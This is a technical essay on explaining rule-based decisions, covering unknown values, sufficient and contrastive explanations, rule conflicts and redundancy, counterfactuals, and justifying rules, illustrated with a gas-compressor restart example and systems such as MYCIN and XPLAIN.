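Many systems have no "undecidable" result and treat a missing fact as a failed condition. One version of this in logic programming is negation as failure, where the program takes a statement to be false if it cannot derive it. This is sensible where the records are complete. If the plant logs every work permit, a job that is not in the log has no permit. But a gas detector can be silent for reasons other than the absence of gas. *Computing and Comparing Semantics of Programs in Multi-valued Logics* describes an alternative for logic programs, the Kripke-Kleene semantics, which assigns "unknown" to any statement that the rules do not determine to be true or false.

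*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an organisation's evidence against security and privacy standards and counts missing data as failure. A condition scores 1 if the organisation supplied the relevant field and its value passes the test, and 0 otherwise. The program rates the organisation compliant with a rule if all the rule's conditions score 1, partially compliant if only some do, and non-compliant if none do. It lists the fields that scored 0 as gaps. Counting missing data as failure is better than silently skipping it, which would let an organisation improve its result by sending less evidence.

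One of the rules, based on the EU's data protection regulation, requires encryption of stored data, encryption of data in transit, and coverage of at least 95%. The invented energy company in the test case had both types of encryption but only 85% coverage, because one database was waiting for an upgrade. It scored 2 out of 3, with coverage listed as the gap. The result would have been the same if the company had sent no coverage figure, even though somebody would then have to find a document rather than upgrade a database.

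Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues tried to break the program with awkward inputs and found that its numerical comparisons do not distinguish absent evidence from evidence that fails the comparison. The problem had not appeared in their main evaluation, where all 11 results matched the expected ones, but the same author had written the rules, the evidence and the expected results.

Counting missing data as failure is at least cautious in that program, because every condition is something the organisation has to show. With a blocking rule, it has the opposite effect. If the compressor's rule engine worked this way, "detector B above 20%" would fail for lack of a signal, R3 would be not met, no gas block would apply under R4, and the compressor would restart with a dead gas detector. If the engineers had instead written "detector B at 20% or below" as a requirement in R4, the missing signal would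 have prevented the restart. The two wordings are equivalent for every actual reading, so an engineer could easily replace one with the other while tidying up the rules. With Kleene's tables, permission is undecidable under both wordings.

Databases can produce a similar mistake even though they have a third value. SQL, the standard language for database queries, evaluates a query's conditions with Kleene's tables but returns only the rows that come out true, so a user cannot tell which of the other rows were false and which were unknown. It can also return rows that may not belong in the answer. Console and colleagues give an example in which one list contains 1 and 2, and another contains 2 and a missing value. An SQL query for the items in the first list that are not in the second returns 1, although the missing value might be 1. If the first list were the plant's compressors and the second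 those with an open gas alarm, compressor 1 would appear to have no alarm, although an alarm recorded without a machine number might belong to it.

*A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites earlier work showing that SQL can return answers that are not certain and omit answers that are. Console and colleagues prove that no two-valued method that respects the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" can guarantee correct answers from incomplete data. A program that reports conditions only as "met" or "not met" can still be useful, but its explanations should make clear which "not met" results are due to missing data.

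### Finding the facts that would settle a case

An engine that detects an undecided case can help to resolve it. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues distinguish two types of undecided case. Their program first checks which legal articles apply to a situation and then which of those the situation satisfies. If some articles apply but the situation satisfies none, the case is indecisive, and the program requests more information. If the situation satisfies articles that clash, such as a permission and a prohibition, the case is contradictory. An obligation and a permission do not clash, and the result is an obligation.

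Unlike the conflict between the two gas readings, this kind of contradiction is between rules, so another measurement would not resolve it. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect it to arise mostly from badly encoded rules or missing exceptions. The program shows the user the conflicting rules, and the user chooses which should prevail. The program stores that choice as a temporary rule, which an expert has to validate.

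For indecisive cases, the program turns each applicable article into a decision tree with one condition at each branch. The simpler of its two search methods follows the tree until it reaches a failure that no alternative can make up for, then asks about that failure. It also ranks the articles by how far down the tree the situation got, assuming that the article with the most progress is the closest to being satisfied.

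The missing fact that the program reports and its ranking of rules can both mislead users. The article on sensitive data requires that the processing be strictly necessary, that there be safeguards for the person's rights, and that one of three further grounds apply, such as protecting somebody's vital interests. A user might supply the missing fact about necessity, run the program again, and only then learn that none of the three grounds is established. The ranking also places a rule that fails on one early condition below a rule that fails on its last three.

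The second method avoids this by removing each failed condition and continuing with the rest, so that it can request all the missing facts together. It also has to remove any conditions that depend on the failed one. For example, if the program cannot establish that the user belongs to a police agency, there is no point in testing whether that agency has jurisdiction.

The search has two weaknesses. First, each check gives only yes or no, so a fact the user left out looks the same as one entered as false, and the program may ask again about something already answered. Second, processing sensitive data is prohibited by default unless the exception is satisfied, so a user who forgot to enter "necessary" would get a definite prohibition, and the search for missing facts would never start. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues have so far run only proof-of-concept tests, and it is unclear how often either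 problem would arise in practice.

### Rules that test for ignorance

A rule can also require that something be unknown. Scott and colleagues print in full MYCIN's RULE109, which concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that an organism is not a contaminant. Its second clause is "It is not known whether the organism is a contaminant". Other clauses require a culture from a sterile source, a fever due to the infection, and at least one abnormal value in the blood count. Another requires that the blood count results be available, so the rule requires some information to be known as well as some to be unknown.

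A clause like this is either met or not met, even when the matter it concerns is unresolved. If nobody knows whether the organism is a contaminant, "it is not known" is met. The compressor's engineers could likewise write a rule that sends a technician with a hand-held meter whenever it is not known whether detector B is above 20%. The missing reading that leaves R3 undecidable would trigger that rule.

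New information can undo a conclusion that depends on something being unknown. Conditions built only from "and", "or" and "not" keep a settled result as more data arrive, but a test that something is unknown can change from met to not met once somebody finds out the answer. The evaluation record must therefore show which facts were established when the program checked the clause. RULE109 draws a conclusion about the same thing that its second clause requires to be unknown, so an auditor who checked the rule against the final state of a consultation might find that clause false only because the rule had fired.

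### What happens when the rules give no answer

An undecidable result leaves open what to do next. That is the job of the fallback policy, which may be to refuse, to ask for more information, or to escalate the case to a person with the authority to decide. A suitable policy depends on why the case is open. At the compressor, the engineers might write down the following:

| Situation | Result of R4 | Fallback policy | What the operator sees |
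|---|---|---|---|
| Detector B is silent | undecidable | Refuse | No permission until somebody repairs detector B |
| Detector B reads 19%, give or take 2 | undecidable | Ask | Measure again with a more accurate meter |
| Detector A and the meter beside it disagree | undecidable | Escalate | The shift supervisor has to find out which one is wrong |
| Vibration is 8.0 mm/s and detector B is silent | not met | None needed | No permission because of R2 |

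The report should state the rule result and the fallback policy separately, as the table does. The compressor stays off in all four situations, but a rule excludes the restart only in the last one.

Keeping the two apart lets managers who think the system refuses too often count how many refusals came from R2 or R3 and how many from the fallback policy. If most came from detectors that gave no reading, the plant needs better detectors, and raising the gas limit would make it less safe without getting the compressor running any sooner.

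## Which conditions decided the outcome

The operator's report on the compressor has eight rows, and only those about the silent gas detector show what to repair. A large rule base can produce hundreds of rows for one decision, so readers need a way to find the few that mattered. "Mattered" can be defined in two ways, which can pick out different rows.

### Sufficient reasons and decisive conditions

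A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give a formula for this. If v is the actual case and D(v) the decision on it, a set of facts S guarantees the decision when

for every possible case x: if x_j = v_j for all j in S, then D(x) = D(v).

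A set of facts about a case is a sufficient reason for the decision if those facts guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are, and removing any one of them would end that guarantee. A case can have several sufficient reasons, and some may contain more facts than others.

A decisive condition is one whose result, if changed while the others stay fixed, would change the decision.

Suppose vibration is 8.0 mm/s, detector A reads 25%, detector B is working again and reads 5%, and the oil is fine. R2 and R3 both block the restart.

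| Change to the case | May the compressor restart? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Vibration falls to 4.2 mm/s | no, because of R3 |
| Detector A falls to 5% | no, because of R2 |
| Both fall | yes |

High vibration and gas at detector A are each a sufficient reason for the refusal. No condition in the record is decisive, so a report limited to decisive conditions would be blank. A report that gave only one of the sufficient reasons could be worse, because mechanics who fixed the vibration would then get a second refusal.

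The mechanics here need the smallest set of facts that would have to change to alter the outcome, which is vibration and detector A together. The technical literature calls this a contrastive explanation. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one fact with every sufficient reason, so a program that has a complete list of one kind can calculate the other.

When conditions can vary independently, a condition is decisive exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason. If a sufficient reason doesn't include the condition, that reason still guarantees the decision when the condition changes. If every sufficient reason includes it, the remaining facts alone can't guarantee the decision.

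When the compressor may restart, the only sufficient reason consists of all five facts about oil pressure, oil temperature, vibration and the two detectors, and each of them is decisive. In the original case, detector B is silent, and under the fallback policy the missing signal alone is enough to keep the machine off. It is also the only decisive condition for whether the compressor may start, since no other single change would allow a restart. For an auditor interested in the result of R4, vibration would be decisive too, because a high reading would change that result from "undecidable" to "not met". A report that calls a condition decisive should therefore state which outcome the condition decides.

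To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all the facts and try leaving out each one in turn, putting it back if the rest no longer guarantee the decision. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) applies this method to decision trees. In the case with two blocking rules, the program can leave out oil pressure, oil temperature and vibration, because gas at detector A is enough. It then has to keep detector A. If it had tried detector A before vibration, it would have ended up with vibration instead. Since the order in which the program tries the facts determines which reason the reader sees, a report on a refusal should give every such reason.

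### Reasons outside the rule that fired

An explanation that gives only the conditions of the rule that fired can leave out something important. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give an example using a decision list, in which the first rule that matches determines the outcome. In a slightly simplified version, the first rule refuses a case if facts 1 and 2 both hold, the second accepts it if fact 3 does not hold, and a default rule refuses everything else.

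If all three facts hold, the first rule fires, and facts 1 and 2 are a sufficient reason for refusal. Fact 3 is also sufficient by itself, because it keeps the accepting rule from firing and leaves only the first rule and the default, which both lead to refusal. Fact 3 does not appear in the rule that fired, but changing the outcome requires changing both fact 3 and one of the other two.

The conditions of the rule that fired may also be too few to explain the outcome. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that if an earlier rule in the list has a different outcome, the explanation must include the facts that kept that earlier rule from firing. The same unwritten condition applies to decision tables with the First hit policy. Unneeded conditions are a milder problem because they make an explanation longer but not incorrect.

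### Conflicting rules and redundant conditions

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) explains when a reader can safely take the reason for an outcome straight from the rule that fired, for rules without an order. The paper writes a rule as a pair (L, o), where L is a set of conditions joined by "and" and o is the outcome. A default rule covers cases where no other rule fires. The paper also allows background constraints on which combinations of facts are possible, such as that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000.

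Two rules overlap if some possible case satisfies the conditions of both. If their outcomes differ, Siala and colleagues call this a negative overlap, and the system needs a way to choose between the outcomes. A rule is redundant if the other rules with the same outcome cover every possible case it covers.

A condition in a rule is locally redundant if the rule's other conditions and the background constraints together imply it. It is globally redundant if removing it would make the rule cover more cases, but other rules with the same outcome already cover all the added cases. A satisfiability solver, which searches for a case that makes a logical formula true, can check all of these properties.

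Their main example has four rules:

| Rule | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | salary above 0, size not 140, age above 10, colour blue, weight above 80 | 1 |
| Rule 2 | salary above 0, size 140 | 1 |
| Rule 3 | salary above 0, weight above 90 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | size above 120, weight below 85 | 0 |

One background constraint is that people have a salary above 0 if and only if they are 18 or older. The others are arithmetic. For example, a weight above 90 is also at least 85.

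A person with a salary of 100, age 30, size 150, colour blue and weight 82 meets all five conditions of rule 1 and both conditions of rule 4, so the two rules conflict. Rules 2 and 4 also conflict, for instance for someone with a salary, size 140 and weight 70. Rules 3 and 4 cannot conflict, because no weight is both above 90 and below 85.

In rule 1, the condition "age above 10" is locally redundant because anyone with a salary is at least 18. The condition "size not 140" is globally redundant. Without it, rule 1 would also cover people of size 140, but they have a salary, so rule 2 already gives them outcome 1.

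Siala and colleagues also call rule 3 redundant, which is wrong for the rules as printed. A person with a salary of 100, age 30, size 150, colour red and weight 95 satisfies rule 3 but fails rule 1 on colour and rule 2 on size. Without rule 3, this person would get the default outcome. The claim would be true if rule 1 had no colour condition.

The background constraints need as much care as the rules. Without the constraint that a weight above 90 is at least 85, the solver would report a conflict between rules 3 and 4 that can never occur. The printed constraints omit the fact that 18 is more than 10, which a solver would need to find the redundant age test if it treats each test as a separate true-or-false symbol.

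For rules whose conditions are simple equalities, Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule fires and no rule with a different outcome overlaps with it, its conditions guarantee the outcome. If no rules with different outcomes overlap anywhere in the rule set and the fired rule has no redundant conditions, its conditions form a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the outcome. A person can then read the explanation directly from the rule. This second result may not hold if the default has the same outcome as the fired rule, because a case that loses one of the rule's conditions may get that outcome anyway. The condition was then unnecessary, but the redundancy checks may not find it.

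Rules that programs learn from data often fail these tests. Orange, a data-mining toolkit, produced rule sets with 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules with different outcomes overlapped. In rule sets from Boomer, another toolkit, 99% of such pairs overlapped. Boomer's rules overlap by design because it combines many rules to make each prediction more accurate, so no single fired rule explains the result.

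In a decision tree, each case follows exactly one path, so overlap is impossible and the main problem is redundancy. The analysis exceeded its one-hour limit on 21 of 196 classification trees from the scikit-learn library. The other 175 all had at least one globally redundant condition, and on average a third of their conditions were globally redundant. The average was 10% for trees with such conditions from Interpretable AI, a commercial product that searches for optimal trees.

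Siala and colleagues also tested Anchor, a program that produces a rule to explain a single prediction by another model. Each rule is meant to be sufficient for its prediction. In all 12 combinations of three datasets and four types of model, they found pairs of rules that conflicted, meaning that both could apply to the same case but give opposite outcomes. The share of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.25% to 9.38%. For a neural network that predicted people's incomes, 3,212 pairs conflicted.

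### How hard the search is

The path through a decision tree can be much longer than the reason for the decision. Suppose the plant had ten gas detectors, and a tree tested them in turn and blocked the restart at the first high reading. If only the tenth detector reads high, the path contains ten tests, although the last reading is enough to block the restart. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that correctly represents such an "or" rule has a path like this, however many detectors there are. In some published trees, 55% to 75% of the paths had redundant tests, even though researchers had designed those trees to be as small as possible.

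Explanations from decision trees are easy to shorten. Izza and colleagues give methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, and the time was negligible in their experiments. For decision lists, however, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every list.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva start their proof with the question of whether any case can reach a list's default rule. For each requirement in a standard logical puzzle, they write a rule that refuses any case that breaks it. A case reaches the default only if it solves the puzzle, so a fast way to answer the question for any list would also solve such puzzles quickly. In their tests, satisfiability solvers worked well in practice and could usually find every explanation.

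*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that explaining decision lists and unordered rule sets remains hard even if every rule is short, but becomes manageable if there are few rules.

Decisive conditions are much easier to find. A program can change one yes-or-no condition at a time and run the rules again, so 40 conditions need only 40 runs. Checking every pair takes 780 more runs and every group of three another 9,880, which is still feasible. Ordyniak and colleagues use the same exhaustive search to show that small contrastive explanations can be found efficiently for any model that a computer can evaluate quickly. The program must skip impossible combinations, such as a 9-year-old with a salary.

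### What carries over to hand-written rules

All the rules in the toolkit experiments came from learning programs, so it is unknown how often engineers write conflicting or redundant rules. The 99% figure for Boomer does not apply to rules written by engineers, because it results from the way Boomer combines rules.

Rules can conflict in any rule base, as they did in the compressor's inspection table, and the explanation must then include the priority or hit policy that settled the conflict. A hand-drawn troubleshooting chart can have long paths as easily as a learned tree. The computational difficulty depends on the form of the rules, regardless of who wrote them. It doesn't matter for the compressor, whose five yes-or-no conditions allow only 32 combinations, but an organisation with 3,000 rules would need a solver.

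In a learned tree, redundant conditions are a by-product of the learning method, but in rules written by people, an engineer may have included one as a safeguard. "Age above 10" adds nothing if the data are correct, but it would catch a record in which a clerk had entered a salary for a nine-year-old. The explanation for an ordinary case can omit this condition, but anyone thinking of deleting it from the rule base should first find out why it is there.

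### Asking a language model what matters

These methods require the result of each condition, but the evidence is often text, such as a contract or a letter. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to judge directly from such text whether a piece of evidence could change the decision. Their method, INTERPACT, marks each condition as met, not met or undecidable. They calculated the decision under each of these three states for the condition that the evidence concerns, holding the other conditions fixed.

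For detector B in the compressor case, the mapping looks like this:

| Detector B above 20% | R4 with vibration at 4.2 mm/s | R4 with vibration at 8.0 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| met | not met | not met |
| not met | met | not met |
| undecidable | undecidable | not met |

Detector B therefore matters at 4.2 mm/s but not at 8.0 mm/s.

Zhang and colleagues built 6,913 pairs of cases from contract reviews and eligibility questions. In most pairs, they made the second case by deleting, reversing, replacing, weakening or strengthening one piece of evidence in the first. The rest were controls with harmless wording changes or irrelevant additions. In the test pairs where an edit changed the result of a condition, the decision stayed the same 53% of the time.

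The trained model was then given only the original cases and judged whether each of 207 pieces of evidence could have changed the decision. It was right 68.28% of the time, compared with 60.07% for the same model without this training. Always answering "no" would have scored 58.9%, because 122 of the 207 pieces could not have changed the decision.

A model that gets nearly one answer in three wrong shouldn't choose which conditions a report leaves out. The model tested was Qwen3.5-4B, which is small by current standards, so the result does not show how well the strongest models would do. But if the results of the conditions are already recorded, this step doesn't need a language model. The rule engine can calculate the mapping exactly, as Zhang and colleagues did to train and check their model.

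A language model is more useful for deciding whether a text meets a condition, and some of its mistakes there will not change the decision. Three reviewers checked 400 of the pairs, whose labels came partly from model judgments, and found the wrong condition result in 37 but the wrong decision in only 15.

### Calculating counterfactuals from rules

Decisive conditions show what would have changed the decision, but users often want to know how to get one particular outcome. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang calculate this for smart homes and offices, where each rule has a priority and the active rule with the highest priority controls the device. Their program collects the rules that would produce the wanted outcome and the active rules that oppose it. There are three possible situations:

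| Situation | What has to change |
|---|---|
| No rule for the wanted outcome is active, and none opposes it | Activate a rule for it |
| A rule for it is active, but opposing rules have higher priority | Deactivate all of those opposing rules |
| No rule for it is active, and at least one opposes it | Deactivate the opposing rules and activate one for it, or activate one with enough priority to override them |

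To activate a rule, the program looks for the smallest set of changes that would make all its conditions true. To deactivate one, it only needs to make one condition false. It may do either indirectly, by getting another rule to fire. If some other active rule keeps restoring a condition, the program has to deactivate that rule as well.

The program rejects any proposal with more than three changes, and drops changes the user can't make, such as different weather, if there are others the user can make. It ranks the remaining proposals by how many changes they involve, how recently the relevant states occurred, how many side effects the changes would have, and how unusual the states are.

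The published example shows why a program should test its answer before showing it to anyone. Alice finds the lamp on and expected it to be off. Four rules control it:

| Priority | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | If it is sunny, turn the lamp off |
| 2 | If the sun has set, turn the lamp on |
| 3 | If the room is empty, turn the lamp off |
| 4 | If it is after 5 p.m., turn the lamp on |

In the paper's example, it is after 5 p.m. and the sun has set. The lamp would have been on even if the room had been empty, contrary to the paper's claim that it would have been off. If 1 is the highest priority, the sunset rule overrides the empty-room rule, and if 4 is the highest, the 5 p.m. rule does. Under these rules, nothing Alice could have done in the room would have turned the lamp off, because every change that would do so involves the weather, the sun or the time. Running the rules again with the room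 empty would have revealed the mistake.

Trapp and colleagues also asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, to compare counterfactuals with ordinary "because" explanations in six scenes. In one scene, a speaker was on. The "because" explanation was that no meeting was taking place and the social room was not empty. The counterfactual was that the speaker would have been off if there had been a meeting. The "because" explanation gives the conditions that together turned the speaker on, while the counterfactual gives one condition that would have changed the outcome.

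Neither type was the clear favourite. Participants found the "because" explanations much easier to read, with an average rating of 4.24 against 2.94, but rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher, at 3.65 against 3.53. They tended to prefer "because" explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and could act on the advice. The researchers told them beforehand that every explanation was correct, so the study could not show whether people would notice a mistake like the one about the lamp.

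## How a rule report differs from a causal account

Suppose the compressor's vibration has risen to 8.0 mm/s, so R2 is met and the machine stays off. A mechanic who reads "vibration above 7.1 mm/s, restart blocked" and asks why could mean any of three questions:

| Question | Possible answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules led the system to this output? | R2, because vibration was 8.0 mm/s | The evaluation record |
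| Why does the rule exist? | Running a machine that shakes this hard can crack its shaft | The people who wrote the rule, or their notes |
| What brought about the situation? | A bearing has worn out | An inspection of the machine |

A rule report explains only the output. R2 does not mention bearings, and loose bolts or an unbalanced rotor would also make the machine shake, so a mechanic who orders a new bearing based on the report is guessing.

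The other two questions are easy to confuse because the same mechanism can appear in the answers to both. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, imagines a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a car's breakdown. Its rule links a spluttering engine to the filter, and the mechanism behind the rule is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Stated generally, this mechanism justifies the rule, and a textbook can supply it. It becomes a causal account when applied to this particular car, and somebody then has to take out the filter and check whether it is clogged.

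### The tetracycline rule

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a program named GUIDON. MYCIN could already show how it had used its rules, so the task looked straightforward, but its explanations turned out to do little for students. One rule forbids prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8. The reasoning behind it has several steps:

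tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bone → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change to the body → do not give the drug

MYCIN stored only the two ends of this chain. It could apply the rule correctly without any information about bones or teeth. A student who asked why a six-year-old could not have the drug would have learned only that the child was under 8.

However, the justification cannot replace the rule. Southwick's retelling of the example gives the age limit as seven, and nothing in the causal chain from bones to teeth shows which number is right.

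Physicians often could not supply the missing steps. Clancey found that when they tried to justify rules they believed and followed, they answered slowly and tentatively, if at all. The missing steps are much the same for every patient, so physicians don't need to go through them each time.

The reasons behind a rule become important in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that a rule protects a child's teeth may decide to break it when the infection could kill the child. Clancey also mentions a form of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley, but which appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after freak winds carried the organism there. MYCIN's rules could not have handled these cases, but a physician who knew how the disease spread could make sense of them.

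Clancey sorts the justifications of MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

| Kind | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | An anaerobic, Gram-negative rod may be a *Bacteroides* |
| Cause | A causal argument | No tetracycline under 8 |
| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant |
| Domain fact | A definition used in the field | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not given adequately |

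A report can usually justify identification, world-fact and domain-fact rules by stating the property, fact or definition. Causal rules need more explanation because the knowledge behind them ranges from well-understood mechanisms to correlations that nobody can explain. Most of MYCIN's causal rules fell between these extremes. They described complications, where doctors know which condition leads to the other but not under what circumstances. A report that justified these rules only as "medical cause" would make them look better founded than they were.

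### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey also identifies three types of knowledge that a program would need besides its rules to explain itself properly. The example is RULE543, under which *E. coli* and two other bacteria are possible causes if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids.

Support is the justification for the rule, which is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the classification that connects this rule to others. Taking steroids is one of several ways a patient's defences may be weakened, and the three bacteria belong to a group of unusual causes of meningitis. Strategy is the plan for what to investigate next, including when to start looking for unusual causes.

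MYCIN's strategy existed mostly in the order of the conditions within its rules. The program established that an infection was meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial because the rule's author had listed the conditions in that order, but it could not explain why the author had done so. In some cases the order had no reason behind it, since MYCIN tried the rules for a goal by number, and the numbers reflected only when somebody had entered the rules.

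A rule can include conditions that don't describe causes. MYCIN's rule on alcoholism and meningitis requires the patient to be older than 17 so that the program doesn't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. A reader could easily misread this condition as meaning that the risk begins at that age.

Clancey describes a program that removes such conditions from 40 rules on bacterial meningitis and relates what remains to the stages of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholics have weak defences and can inhale secretions, which lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. This is far more helpful than the rule alone, but a rule's conditions generally provide evidence for only one stage, and the reader has to assume the others. Here, the reader has to assume that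 bacteria travelled from the patient's lungs to the membranes around the brain, because no one has observed it.

### Keeping the grounds for each rule

In 1979, medical students and fellows tried out a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at high doses. One of them asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) recalls that he had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could describe its steps, such as setting a reduction factor of 0.75 when blood calcium was above 10, but it had no information about why calcium mattered. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

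Programmers can write a justification next to each rule, but it may become outdated if they change the rule and not the text. Swartout addressed this with XPLAIN, a system that wrote major parts of the digitalis program and recorded how it derived each step.

XPLAIN starts with a model of causal facts. For example, low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance. It also has general principles, each with a goal, a causal pattern and a method. One principle has the goal of anticipating an overdose:

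- Pattern: some finding about the patient causes a dangerous effect that the drug also causes.
- Method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, maintain it.

XPLAIN searches the causal model for everything that fits the pattern. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so it creates a check for each. It then breaks these checks into smaller steps until the computer can run them, and stores the whole tree of goals.

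If a physician later asks why the program requests a potassium value, XPLAIN finds the principle behind that step and fills in the facts that matched it. The resulting explanation is that low potassium and digitalis can lead to the same disturbance, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. XPLAIN also leaves out steps that are only bookkeeping, which cluttered the older program's explanations.

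The program and its justifications agree because they come from the same model, but their agreement is not evidence that the model is true. If somebody entered a false causal fact, XPLAIN would write an unnecessary check and justify the check convincingly. The printed replies also explain only why the program reduces the dose, not why it reduces it by a particular amount.

### Reasoning from effects to causes

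Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, put causal links into the network their prototype reasoned with. They rated each concept for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, the prototype explained that the glands raise calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

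Shortening a causal chain can make it look stronger than it is. In the network, the step from calcium in the urine to calcium stones has a certainty factor of only 0.5. The short answer, that high blood calcium causes stones, leaves this step out.

Wallis and Shortliffe also distinguish cause-effect rules from effect-cause rules. The destruction of a fetus's red blood cells raises the level of bilirubin, a breakdown product, in the amniotic fluid. Doctors infer the destruction from the bilirubin, but this inference is less certain because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. The prototype therefore explained an effect-cause rule by stating the relationship from cause to effect and then listing the other possible causes.

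Bayes' theorem shows how much the other causes matter. Suppose that 2% of a plant's machines have a worn bearing and 6% have loose bolts, that no machine has both, and that nothing else causes heavy vibration. Vibration exceeds the limit in 90% of the machines with a worn bearing and 60% of those with loose bolts. Then

P(worn bearing | heavy vibration) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.06) = 0.018 / 0.054 = 1/3.

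In this example, a worn bearing nearly always causes heavy vibration, yet two out of three machines with heavy vibration have loose bolts. Wallis and Shortliffe considered it more realistic to ask the expert directly how certain the effect-cause rule is, because doctors rarely have the background frequencies needed to calculate it.

### Hempel's model and the flagpole

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern debate about explanation from the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential advocate was Carl Hempel. On this model, also called the covering-law model, one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. A rule report has a similar form. R2 is the general statement, the reading of 8.0 mm/s is the fact, and the refusal follows from them.

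The best-known objection to the model is that explanation has a direction that logic alone does not supply. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30° above the horizon. From geometry and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce that the shadow is 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, long. This deduction explains the length of the shadow. One can deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow just as validly, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height.

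When an engine executes a rule, the order of execution sets the direction of explanation. The engine read the vibration, tested it against 7.1 and then withheld permission. An auditor might deduce from a refusal and the other readings that vibration must have been above 7.1, but this deduction does not explain the vibration and would not appear in the evaluation record.

The objection does apply to effect-cause rules. Suppose a diagnostic program has the rule "if vibration is above 7.1 mm/s, suspect a worn bearing". Its report might read "worn bearing suspected because vibration is 8.0 mm/s". This correctly explains why the program suspects the bearing, but it doesn't explain why the bearing is worn. As in the flagpole example, that would treat an effect as a cause, since the vibration results from the wear. "Because" can introduce either evidence or a cause, so the report's wording has to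 make clear which is meant.

The objection also applies to a correct derivation that the engine never carried out. In one decision list from the previous section, a fact guarantees the refusal, but the engine stopped at an earlier rule and never tested that fact.

When the engine did use the rule, one can also call the rule report a causal account, though only of the output. Evaluating R2 is a physical event that makes the computer withhold the start signal. If the engineers had deleted R2 and everything else had been in order, the compressor would have started. Southwick likewise distinguishes Hempel's kind of explanation, which accounts for an observation about the world, from an account of how a program reached its conclusion.

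For legal and conventional rules, there may be no deeper mechanism. EU law makes some uses of sensitive police data unlawful, and a request for such a use is forbidden because of that law, not because of a hidden process in the data. One can still ask why legislators adopted the law, but an account of the harm that leaked data can do would not show which condition a particular request failed. Similarly, an applicant's income may have fallen because their employer closed, but the lending rule depends only on the income.

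Many technical rules are partly conventional too. Damage to a machine increases gradually with vibration, with no sudden change in the metal at 7.1 mm/s. Physics can justify a limit near that level, but if the system allows a restart at 7.0 and refuses one at 7.2, it does so because the engineers set the limit at 7.1.

### Finding causes by intervention

If causes are what would have changed the outcome, one can look for them by changing things. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, do this for simulated cars that crash into obstacles. A neural network steers the car, and the method treats it as a black box. They define two types of explanation:

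- A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when every other obstacle is gone.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. The compressor with high vibration and a gas alarm was similar, because fixing either problem left the other in place. An engineer needs a sufficient explanation to reproduce a failure and a necessary one to prevent it.

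These definitions are weaker than their names suggest. A sufficient reason for a rule's decision guarantees that decision whatever the other facts are. A sufficient explanation here only has to produce the crash on a track without the other obstacles, and adding one might make the car swerve and miss obstacle 6. A necessary explanation has to prevent only this crash, so the car may hit something else instead.

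Testing every set of obstacles is slow, because 15 obstacles form 32,768 sets. The researchers instead try 50 random removals and give each obstacle a score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest set containing it that changed the outcome. They then remove the obstacles with the highest scores first. This took fewer simulations than an exhaustive search in every setting, with reductions ranging from about 5% to well over half.

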